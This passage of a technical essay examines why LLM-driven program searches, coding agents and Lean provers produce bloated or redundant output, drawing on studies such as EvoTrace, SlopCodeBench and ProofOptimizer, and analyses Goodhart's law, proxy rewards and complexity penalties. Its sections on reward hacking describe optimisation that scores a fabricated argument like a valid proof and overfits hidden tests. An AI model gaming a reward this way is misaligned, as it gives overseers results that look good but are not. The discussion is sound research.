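Pelleriti and colleagues found much less growth. Their dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 runs of 100 iterations each, across four frameworks, five language models and 16 tasks. On mathematical tasks, such as packing circles into a square, the best program had a median length 1.33 times that of the seed, the program the run started from. It had 1.70 times as many numeric constants. On competitive programming problems, where the seeds were already large, both ratios stayed near 1.0.

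The growth is modest partly because few edits accumulate. A typical run produces about 100 programs, but most are on branches that don't lead to the winning program. The median winning program was only six edits from its seed on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming problems. A program that grows to 1.33 times its original length over six edits grows by about 5% per edit. At that rate, 20 successive edits would produce a program 2.6 times as long as the seed, so EvoTrace and *LLM-Meta-SR* may disagree less than their main figures suggest.

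If a program grows by a third while its score rises, the added code may be needed. To see how much the later changes contributed, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their numeric constants. A language model chose up to eight constants in each program, and a standard optimiser tried 24 settings. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. The researchers also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the same run, and 13 matched or beat it. In those 13 cases, any structure the search added later was not needed to reach the final score.

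These searches do sometimes delete code. Pelleriti and colleagues sorted edits into nine overlapping types, one of which, pruning, removes a phase or feature and keeps the rest of the program. In one run on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks for points placed so that no three form a small triangle, an edit deleted the final phase of the optimisation and the score rose by 0.067. The same edit also retuned several constants, so the deletion may not explain the gain. Retuning constants was the most common type of edit, and it often accompanied composition, the type that adds a new component beside the existing ones.

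Removing components one at a time and re-scoring the program would show how much of its code does nothing. The software accompanying EvoTrace supports such tests, but the paper's main analyses cover types of edit, repeated lines, re-run prompts and retuned constants. The share of redundant code in these programs is therefore unknown.

The searches often added back lines they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched a line that an earlier edit in the same lineage had removed, typically five iterations before. One run deleted the setting `cooling_rate = 0.99992` and restored it, then did both again. The share of repeated lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. According to an appendix, the rate also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments, so the share of exact repeats may be below 30%. This repetition wastes effort but doesn't necessarily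 make a program longer.

Pelleriti and colleagues could also test for overfitting on the programming problems, because these come from contests with private test cases that the search never uses. In nine of 30 cases, the private score fell although the public score rose, and three of these drops exceeded 200 rating points. On one problem, the OpenEvolve framework gained 1,606 points on the private tests while another framework, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610. Programs for these problems typically stayed close to the length of their seeds, so length would have been a poor sign of overfitting.

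Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, describe a case in which a much simpler design beat those found by search. They studied agent scaffolds, programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. Two evolutionary systems and a random sampler each proposed scaffolds and selected the best using questions from a 2024 mathematics competition. On the 2025 questions, the accuracy of every selected scaffold fell by more than 10%. The simpler design asked the model the same question five or ten times and took the most common answer. Its accuracy fell by only about 5%, and it beat all the selected scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

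The random sampler overfitted too, although it did not build on earlier programs, so the overfitting did not require an accumulation of edits. The scores were noisy, and choosing the highest one favoured scaffolds that had been lucky. Gideoni and colleagues then evaluated the sampler's most promising scaffolds more often and compared them using a method less sensitive to chance. This was enough, without any penalty on size, for the selected scaffold to do about as well as the ten-answer vote.

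### The model's habits and the reward

Programs could grow because of the reward, as in the classical theories of bloat, or because of the way language models write code. Removing selection separates these two causes. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model alter a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, whatever the program did. The programs were written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid. To compare their structures, Gurkan and colleagues reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps the conditions and loops but replaces specific actions and directions with placeholders.

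The experiment used 50 wordings of the prompt and three starting programs, which gave 150 chains. The median chain visited only about 10 different skeletons in 300 steps. Random mutation, as used in genetic programming, visited about 143, even with a depth limit to stop growth from inflating the count. In one chain, the language model soon settled into alternating between two programs.

A chain that keeps returning to the same few programs cannot grow indefinitely, so the result resembles Tackett's finding that programs did not grow without selection. It is only indirect evidence about size, though, because Gurkan and colleagues counted distinct programs and did not report their lengths. The programs a model returns to could still be longer than the one it started from. The result also suggests that the repeated lines in EvoTrace come largely from the language model, since the same kind of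 repetition occurs without a score.

The prompt and the model both made a large difference. When the prompt asked for "a small mutation", chains averaged 1.7 skeletons, but when it asked for "exploratory modifications", they averaged 140. Claude Sonnet 4 kept to a single skeleton in some chains, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on reached as many as 225. *LLM-Meta-SR* found a similar effect on code length. In its runs without length control, adding design advice to the prompt cut the code from 222 lines to 80 with one model and from 211 to 124 with the other, although the reward stayed the same. A reward that ignores length allows growth, but how much occurs depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

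Selection by score may also matter less in these searches than in genetic programming. Gideoni and colleagues tested a baseline that shows the model a random choice of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score, and picks the best program only at the end. With the same $20 budget, it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. They did not measure whether its programs were shorter than ShinkaEvolve's.

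### Code that only has to pass tests

Coding agents, which write and edit software for a user, can add redundant code even when they receive no score while working. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 language models on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and must extend its own code from the previous stage. It never sees the tests or their results, and nothing selects among alternative versions of its code.

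Programs should get longer as they gain features, so Orlanski and colleagues used measures that do not rise with length alone. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate the structure of other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how far complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. Each function $f$ has a weight

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)},$$

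where CC, the cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a CC above 10.

Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the agents' attempts between the first stage and the last, and erosion rose in 77%. Nearly all the increase in verbosity came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical blocks of code where one shared helper function would have been enough.

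The agents' code also scored much higher than human code, averaging 0.44 for verbosity and 0.68 for erosion, against 0.19 and 0.34 for 473 open-source Python projects. Verbosity grew by 0.0144 per stage for the agents, and by a median of 0.0022 between sampled versions of the human projects. Both comparisons probably exaggerate the difference. Orlanski and colleagues based their list of wasteful patterns partly on agent-written code, so it catches agents' faults better than people's. A stage that adds a whole feature is also not equivalent to a revision of a mature project, which may change very little. The rise in the agents' scores within their own attempts does not depend on the comparison with human code.

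A prompt that listed verbose and over-engineered patterns to avoid lowered average verbosity by 27.5% to 35.6% on three OpenAI models. Verbosity still rose from stage to stage at about the same rate, except with GPT-5.4, whose code improved. The share of stages at which the code passed every test also fell, by an average of 2.4 percentage points. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, it fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

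These agents worked without seeing a score, so their habits were enough to produce redundant code. Rewards during training may have shaped those habits, but *SlopCodeBench* cannot separate that effect from the influence of the human-written code the models learned from.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that pass automated tests. It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI agents, of which 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had once accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR's estimate adjusts for this strictness.

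That half includes patches rejected for other reasons, so it does not estimate over-elaboration. Maintainers could cite code quality, a category that covers verbose code but also any departure from a project's conventions. They rejected other patches for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code, and the technology news site The Decoder points out that many of the rejections were for functional errors. The fixes were also small, averaging about 17 changed lines in the human versions, which left little room for unnecessary code. METR adds that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human contributors, and that the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

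### Machine-checked proofs

The training reward is easier to identify for machine-checked proofs. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can verify. Developers train language models to prove theorems in Lean by rewarding them for proofs that the checker accepts, regardless of length. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) blames this reward for proofs that are correct but convoluted and full of redundant steps. For example, the model Seed-Prover wrote a 4,357-line proof of one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 16 times as much text as the corresponding proof in ordinary mathematical language.

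To shorten such proofs, Gu and colleagues first run a program that deletes every step that doesn't change the state of the proof, then use a language model trained to simplify what remains. During training, the model proposed four simplifications of each of about 145,000 proofs, and Lean checked which were valid. The model then learned from the shortest valid versions that were at least 20% shorter than the original, and the process repeated. In a variant that uses reinforcement learning, the reward for a valid proof is the fraction by which it is shorter than the original, and the reward for an invalid proof is zero. To shorten a proof, the trained model generates many versions, keeps the shortest valid one and repeats the process on that version.

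Gu and colleagues tested this on proofs by another model, Goedel-Prover-V2. On 194 proofs from the benchmark miniF2F, the average length fell from 334 tokens to 75, and the average reduction per proof was 87.9%. On 75 proofs of harder, university-level problems from PutnamBench, the average length fell from 1,468 tokens to 811, and the average reduction per proof was 57.2%. One proof of a Putnam problem shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76.

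Deleting steps that did nothing shortened the average miniF2F proof by only about a tenth, from 334 tokens to 302. Most of the saving came from replacing steps that contributed to the proof in a roundabout way. Finding the replacements took six rounds of 64 attempts per proof and two more rounds of 1,024. The need for so much search fits the argument that a solution has many more long versions than short ones.

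When a proposed simplification of a proof failed, Gu and colleagues gave it to Goedel-Prover-V2 to repair, along with the error messages. The prover fixed 62% of the failures on miniF2F, but most of the repaired proofs were longer than the proofs they were meant to simplify. Even after useless steps were removed, only 4.8% were shorter than the best simplification already found.

After shortening, 28% of the proofs ran at least 1.5 times as fast in Lean, and a model trained on the shortened proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F than one trained on the originals. These results show that the proofs were longer than necessary, but not that the reward was the cause. Gu and colleagues did not compare provers trained with and without a reward for brevity, and earlier tools had also shortened Lean proofs written by people.

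The same problem of comparison arises with a more famous result, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by OpenAI's AI in October 2026. The hypothesis held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm takes roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ steps for a problem with $n$ variables. If someone finds a simpler proof, that alone would be weak evidence that the AI's proof was over-elaborate, because mathematicians simplify one another's proofs too, and such a prominent result is likely to attract many people looking for a shorter one. A simpler proof may also rest on a new idea, in which case the original need not have contained any redundant steps.

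## Is this a case of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who, writing about monetary policy in 1975, said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) point out in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that most people know the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

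The law accounts well for components that fit noise. It accounts poorly for redundant components, because adding them doesn't raise the measure.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

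In regressional Goodhart, the proxy $M$ equals the goal $G$ plus noise. A candidate with a very high $M$ probably has both a high $G$ and some luck, so its $G$ is predictably lower than its $M$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Noise-fitting is also regressional. If $G$ is accuracy on new data and $M$ is accuracy on the scoring data, choosing the highest $M$ favours candidates that happen to match the noise. The agent scaffolds that Gideoni and colleagues studied are a clear example, because their accuracy fell on the following year's questions. The effect is stronger in a search for formulas, because an optimiser also tunes the constants to the noise, and a larger formula has more constants to tune.

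*Embedded Agency* suggests that this form is the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Suppose that true accuracy $G$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the score $M$ adds noise with variance $v$. The best estimate of $G$ is then $M/(1+v)$. A small formula with $v = 0.1$ and a score of 2.5 has an estimated accuracy of 2.27, while a large, flexible formula with $v = 0.5$ and a score of 3 has an estimated accuracy of 2. The correction reverses the ranking, in effect penalising the larger formula for its flexibility.

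Overfitting also involves extremal effects, which occur when optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Among polynomials with two or three coefficients, a better fit to five points is some evidence of a better curve. A polynomial with five coefficients can pass through any five points with different $x$ values, so its perfect fit is no evidence that the curve is better.

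Too much simplicity can also cause extremal effects. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a proxy built on a low-degree polynomial, chosen because the higher-order terms are small in the observed range. Selecting for high values of that proxy can lead to a region where the omitted terms are large.

In the causal kind of Goodhart's law, someone changes the proxy without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the idea to the length of AI-written answers. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a model of human ratings may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by that model's score then produces longer answers that are no better. This mechanism requires a reward for length, which a measure of fit alone does not provide.

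The adversarial kind of Goodhart's law involves another agent with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras for the money. Dead code in genetic programming, such as a useless branch of a formula, has no goals, so this mechanism does not explain it.

Redundancy comes closest to regressional Goodhart. Suppose the designer's goal is $G = F - C$, where $F$ is fit and $C$ is complexity in the same units. A reward of $F$ then equals $G + C$, with complexity in place of the noise. But selecting for high $F$ raises average complexity only if complex candidates tend to fit better. If fit and complexity are unrelated, average complexity may still be high because long versions of a solution outnumber short ones, but selecting for fit has not raised it.

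Price's theorem gave the same condition for growth in a population. Bloat can meet this condition indirectly, for example, when padding protects a program's offspring without raising the program's own score.

### When fit and simplicity compete

Optimising an incomplete reward can do harm even without noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows this in a model where the things people value compete for a shared resource.

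In the model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s_1, \dots, s_L$. The true value $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. A state is feasible if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ (here a constraint, not complexity) is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Once $C(s)$ reaches 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. A robot receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. It changes the state gradually, always keeping it feasible, until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

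"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four attributes can sum to at most 100. If the proxy includes only two of these attributes, the true value rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever two the designers choose.

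Theorem 1 states that if the process settles at some state $s^*$, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. For the proof, suppose a missing attribute $k$ were above its floor. Lowering it slightly would reduce $C$, leaving slack for a small increase in an attribute the proxy includes. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the process could not have settled at $s^*$.

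Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this outcome is unsurprising and may not be suboptimal, since the floor may be a good value for an attribute. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which optimisation is sure to do harm. Suppose that, for every level of value $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Then, for any $u$, a low enough floor on any one missing attribute guarantees that the true value ends at or below $u$. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy. Roughly, compactness means that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the state impossible or bad.

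To apply this to model search, let $F$ be fit and $S$ simplicity, both at least 0. Let the true value be $F + S$ and the constraint be $F^2 + S^2 \le 100$. A search that starts where $F^2 + S^2 = 100$ and is rewarded only for $F$ moves down this table.

| Fit $F$ | Simplicity $S$ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.66 | 13.66 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8.66 | 5 | 13.66 |
| 9.5 | 3.12 | 12.62 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

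Along the limit, a small gain in fit requires a loss of simplicity $F/S$ times as large. This ratio is 0.58 at the start, so the trade is worth making. It reaches 1 when $F$ and $S$ are equal and is about 3 in the fourth row. The search continues anyway because its reward does not include the loss of simplicity.

As Theorem 1 predicts, simplicity ends at its minimum. The damage is limited because that minimum is 0, so the value cannot fall below 10. Complexity measured as a count of components has no such limit. Suppose that the best fit available with $n$ components is $n/(n+1)$ and that each component lowers the true value to the designer by 0.01. The true value peaks at 0.81 with nine components, falls to about −0.01 with 100, and reaches −9 with 1,000. Fit improves throughout, so a reward for fit alone favours ever larger candidates. Similarly, Langdon and Banzhaf's largest populations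 kept improving their fit as their trees grew.

### Redundant parts outside the trade-off

Theorem 1 assumes that giving up some simplicity during the search always allows a better fit. Components that fit noise satisfy this assumption because each one lowers the error on the scoring data, but redundant components don't, because they add complexity without improving the fit.

In the example, a candidate with redundant parts lies inside the limit, at a point such as $F = 7$, $S = 5$. Removing those parts could raise $S$ to as much as 7.14 without reducing fit. A search that maximised $F$ would never end at such a point, because it could trade the simplicity gained by removing them for better fit. The theorem therefore predicts elaborate results in which every part contributes to the score. The model's constraint does not describe a search that returns three resistors where one would do.

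The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* argues that an imperfect proxy does harm only when there are trade-offs. Its example is the old story of Soviet nail factories, which were judged on the number of nails and produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Changing the mould affected both the number of nails and their size, but adding machines affected only the number, so the number was a good target for decisions about adding machines. A commenter on the post considers an example almost identical to the one with $F$ and $S$, and notes that raising one attribute improves the total until the search reaches the boundary.

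The post adds that real organisations have usually made the easy improvements already, so improving one measure further harms another. Searches that begin with tiny programs are in a similar position. A one-node program cannot get any simpler, so improving its fit means making it more complex, though at that stage the better fit is usually worth the added complexity.

Once the fit is as good as it can be, the trade-off between simplicity and fit disappears. If a formula reproduces noise-free data exactly, every longer version of it has the same score, and the search drifts towards the long versions because there are more of them. If parts accumulate only because they improve the fit, growth should stop when the fit stops improving, whereas if drift or protection from damage is responsible, growth can continue. In one of Langdon and Banzhaf's runs, growth continued after the last improvement,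 so that part of it cannot have been a trade of simplicity for fit.

A looser idea of proxy failure does cover redundancy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a reward as a compression of a complicated goal. Compression gives different behaviours the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may earn equal rewards, just as the single resistor and the chain of three do. But Wang and colleagues also argue that strong optimisation pushes a model towards the bad behaviours in each group because they are easier ways to score. Redundant components are not usually an easier way to score. Searches find them because there are so many of them, or because they protect working code.

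### Counting simplicity at the wrong weight

Adding simplicity to the reward does not guarantee a good proxy, because its weight may be wrong. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model insightful but limited, because it covers only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy can also include every attribute but give them the wrong weights.

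Cross and colleagues study proxies of that kind in terms of the Pareto front, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. When the feasible states are bounded, some proxy that rises with every attribute will drive the true value down to $\eta$ or lower if and only if the front contains a point worth $\eta$ or less. In the example with $F$ and $S$, the front is the quarter-circle, and its worst points are the two ends, each worth 10. A badly designed reward that includes both attributes can therefore do as much damage as one that leaves out simplicity.

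The next table gives the point that maximises $F + wS$ for different weights $w$, with the true weight still equal to 1.

| Weight $w$ | Fit $F$ | Simplicity $S$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 10.95 |
| 0.5 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 1 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 2 | 4.47 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 9.95 | 10.95 |

A moderate error in the weight, such as halving or doubling it, reduces the value by only about 5% here. A weight ten times too large does as much harm as one ten times too small, but this symmetry comes from the shape of this particular limit.

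Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They also note that including every attribute helps, because perfect optimisation then always ends on the front. For model search, this means that any positive weight on simplicity would remove every redundant component if the search could find the true maximum of its reward.

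### Effort as the scarce resource

Simplicity might also compete with fit for effort. A search has a limited number of attempts, and any it spends on tidying up a candidate are not available for improving the fit. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, analyse this kind of competition, starting from five axioms:

- The quality of the work has at least two dimensions.
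- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the work has.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a finite amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
- When an agent can combine tools, the number of dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools.

The last axiom also supports a result about agents with many tools. As an agent gains tools, the share of quality that the evaluation covers shrinks towards zero unless evaluation resources grow as fast as the square of the number of tools.

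The main result rests on the other four axioms and on some further assumptions. Effort on each dimension has diminishing returns and affects only that dimension, and the agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum. Let $w_i$ be the weight the designer gives to dimension $i$ and $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation. The agent's own weight is

$$a r_i + (1-a)w_i$$

for a dimension that the evaluation covers, and $(1-a)w_i$ for one that it does not. The number $a$, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's real objective.

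Wang and Huang prove that the agent then never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the designer would want, and puts in strictly less whenever both the ideal and the actual effort are above zero. The overall result is worse than the same total effort could have achieved. Total effort is fixed, and some of it moves to the covered dimensions because an uncovered dimension keeps only the fraction $1-a$ of its true weight, while every covered dimension keeps a larger fraction.

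The example with $F$ and $S$ is a special case. If each attribute equals the square root of the effort spent on it and total effort is 100, the limit is again $F^2 + S^2 \le 100$. If the designer's weights and the evaluation's weight on fit are all 1, the agent maximises $F + (1-a)S$. When $a = 0.5$, the outcome matches the row for weight 0.5 in the last table, and simplicity gets 20% of the effort instead of 50%. When $a = 0.9$, it gets 1%.

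The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that people paid for measured performance shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure, which is the core of the problem here. Wang and Huang acknowledge that their finding about effort is an instance of that result, and present a distortion index as their own contribution. The index is the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the designer's weight. Developers can estimate it before deployment if they can calculate how a reward model responds to each dimension. If a reward model gives higher scores to long answers while its designer values brevity, the index for length is above 1 and predicts answers that are too long.

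The result matters for simplicity when being simple takes work, as it clearly can. Gu and colleagues needed a long search to shorten their proofs, and a reward for valid proofs alone would not have rewarded that search. But the model also assumes that a dimension with no effort has no quality. This can be false for an agent that writes formulas from scratch, since it can produce a short formula without effort by stopping early.

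The result also does not predict growth, because it compares a single division of effort with the ideal one and does not model how candidates change over time. It does not imply a large loss either, since the size of the loss depends on $a$ and on the returns to effort. Wang and Huang accept that the effect weakens when work on a covered dimension also improves an uncovered one, as when a better idea makes a formula both more accurate and shorter. Adding size to the evaluation helps, but simplicity still gets too little effort if its weight is too low.

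### When does further optimisation still help?

An imperfect proxy can remain worth optimising for a long time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the case $M = G + \xi$, where the proxy $M$ is the goal $G$ plus an independent error $\xi$. They select the candidates with the highest $M$ and calculate how $G$ changes as the selection becomes stricter. The result depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur.

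If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the top candidates fades extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential distribution, the average goal value rises and then levels off. If the error follows a power law, extreme errors are far more common, and the average goal value rises but then falls back to that of unselected candidates. This happens because the top candidates score highly almost entirely because of their errors. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that even a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal may only be safe for picking the top 49% of candidates, and one with a correlation of 0.99 may only be safe for picking the top 14%.

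Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and distinguish four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens as selection on the proxy becomes stricter |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
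| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The average goal falls towards its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the power-law case strong because the correlation turns negative. But under the 2025 definitions it is weak, because the goal returns to its average, not its minimum.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the outcome is benign when the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, even if the two are correlated. They also construct a strong case of Goodhart's law, in which the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the goal is close to zero. Maximising the proxy then drives the goal to zero and, surprisingly, does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. How the error depends on the goal can therefore matter as much as how often large errors occur.

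Dependence of this kind is normal in overfitting. Take the cubic that passed through all five measurements of the line $y = x$ and add the term

$$c(x+2)(x+1)x(x-1)(x-2).$$

This term is zero at every measured point, so the fit is perfect for any value of $c$. At $x = 3$ the term equals $120c$, so the formula predicts $4.4 + 120c$. The true value there is 3. The formula predicts 124.4 when $c = 1$ and 3 when $c$ is about −0.0117. All these formulas fit the data equally well and receive the same reward, so the gap between measured and true accuracy is largest where true accuracy is worst. Which formula a search returns depends on the search's other tendencies, so the theorems about independent errors do not apply.

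Hard optimisation is safe when $M$ and $G$ differ by at most a small $\varepsilon$ for every candidate the search can reach. The search then loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of goal value. The candidate with the best $G$ has an $M$ no more than $\varepsilon$ below that $G$, and the candidate the search picks has an $M$ at least as high. The picked candidate's own $G$ is at most $\varepsilon$ below its $M$. With enough data, limiting the size of formulas can help keep $\varepsilon$ small, because small formulas have fewer ways to match noise. The formulas with an arbitrary $c$ show what can happen without a bound on $\varepsilon$.

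*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI cannot know in advance which outcome they face, because nobody can write down the true goal or measure how the proxy departs from it. It concludes that such systems need a limit on optimisation. Designers of model searches are usually better placed, because they can count a model's components and test its predictions on new data, so they can often see when further optimisation has stopped helping.

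### Overfitting and held-out tests

Several researchers treat overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. The average error on a sample is a proxy for the error on all the data the model will be used on, and beyond some point, lowering the sample error can raise the overall error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take this view, but say their analysis cannot yet predict when overfitting will occur. It is unclear which probability distribution should describe the models that training produces. Maier and colleagues treat a finite sample as a second source of misspecification, alongside a badly chosen objective.

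A commenter on *Constructing Goodhart* calls overfitting as straightforward an example of Goodhart's law as anyone needs. Someone replying agrees that it fits, but objects that most remedies for overfitting do not carry over to Goodhart problems in fields such as management. The objection also applies within model search, because the standard remedy for overfitting does not fix redundancy.

That remedy is to hold back some data and test the finished model on it. The test exposes the cubic, but it cannot expose three resistors that could be replaced by one, because both circuits make the same predictions. Using the held-back data to choose among candidates does not solve this, since the two circuits still tie. It also makes the held-back score part of the reward, so a long search can then overfit the held-back data too.

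More data has the same limitation. Maier and colleagues observe that regularisation (adding terms to an objective to favour simpler or more robust models) would be unnecessary with complete data and unlimited computing power. That is true if prediction is the only goal. With unlimited data, the cubed term in the example would shrink to zero, but a chain of sixty one-ohm resistors would still behave exactly like a single 60-ohm resistor. Finding the surplus resistors takes circuit theory, or a test that removes parts and refits the rest.

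## How much should one unit of complexity cost?

A reward that penalises complexity has the form $F - \lambda C$, where $F$ is fit and $C$ is complexity. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is the gain in fit needed to justify one more unit of complexity. Designers often choose it by hand, and the choice can decide which candidate wins. In *CosmoGen*, Castelão and Tereno (2025) evolved formulas for the density of dark energy, the unknown component that cosmologists use to explain the accelerating expansion of the universe. Their search scored formulas only on misfit. Afterwards they ranked the results by misfit plus the number of nodes in the formula's tree, a weight of 1 per node. This puts a 10-node formula first among the twenty they list. A weight of 3 would put a 9-node formula first, and a weight of 4 would put a 6-node formula first.

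Statisticians can derive the weight instead, once they have decided what the model is for and how noisy the data are.

### Correcting the score for new data

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalises a model for the gap between its fit to the scoring data and its expected fit to new data. For $n$ measurements with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the true curve has an expected sum of squared errors of $n\sigma^2$. A fitted formula with $k$ adjustable constants that can represent the true curve has a lower expected sum on the scoring data, $(n-k)\sigma^2$, because each constant lets it follow the noise a little. On fresh measurements at the same points, its expected sum is higher than the true curve's, at $(n+k)\sigma^2$, because its constants still reflect the old noise.

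The score is therefore too good by $2\sigma^2$ per constant, and AIC adds that amount back. This correction is exact for formulas linear in their constants, such as polynomials, and approximately right for others when there are many measurements per constant.

The general version replaces squared error with the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the data. If $\hat L$ is the likelihood at the best-fitting constants, then

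$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln \hat L + 2k,$$

and the model with the lowest value wins. For Gaussian noise of unknown size, $-2\ln\hat L$ equals $n\ln(\text{RSS}/n)$ plus a constant that is the same for every model, where RSS is the residual sum of squares, the total squared error on the scoring data.

### Averaging over the constants

Bayesian statistics reaches a penalty without adding one. The Bayesian evidence for a model $M$, also called the marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data $D$ averaged over all the values that the constants $\theta$ might take:

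$$p(D\mid M) = \int p(D\mid M,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta.$$

The prior $p(\theta\mid M)$ says how plausible each value was before anyone saw the data.

A model's probabilities for all possible datasets must sum to 1, so a flexible model has to spread them thinly. Suppose a constrained model can produce 10 datasets and a flexible one can produce 1,000, each with equal probability. If both can produce the observed dataset, the constrained model gave it a probability of 1/10 and the flexible one 1/1,000. The evidence favours the constrained model by 100 to 1, although both fit perfectly. This argument goes back at least to Harold Jeffreys in 1939. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, credit the physicist David MacKay with perhaps the clearest statement of it.

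For a model with one constant, the evidence is roughly the best-fit likelihood times the Occam factor, which is the width of the constant's plausible range after seeing the data divided by the width before. If the prior allowed a range of 10 and the data narrow it to 0.1, the factor is 1/100, which lowers the log evidence by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. A constant that needs fine tuning is therefore penalised more than one for which many values work.

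The range after seeing the data usually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so each constant costs $\tfrac12\ln n$ plus an amount that does not depend on $n$. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, derive the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, in this way. They assume that the likelihood has a sharp peak and that the prior is smooth around it, and they keep only the terms that grow with the amount of data:

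$$\text{BIC} = -2\ln\hat L + k\ln n.$$

They also count the unknown noise level as a constant, which adds the same amount to every model's BIC. The log evidence is then about $-\text{BIC}/2$. Dropping the other terms makes BIC easy to compute, but Lotfi and colleagues call it a crude approximation because it ignores the prior.

### One example with 100 measurements

Suppose model A has 3 constants and an RSS of 52 on 100 measurements, while model B has 6 constants and an RSS of 46. The last column shows what happens if B fits slightly less well.

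| | A (RSS 52) | B (RSS 46) | B (RSS 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| $n\ln(\text{RSS}/n)$ | −65.4 | −77.7 | −69.3 |
| AIC | −59.4 | −65.7 | −57.3 |
| BIC | −51.6 | −50.0 | −41.7 |

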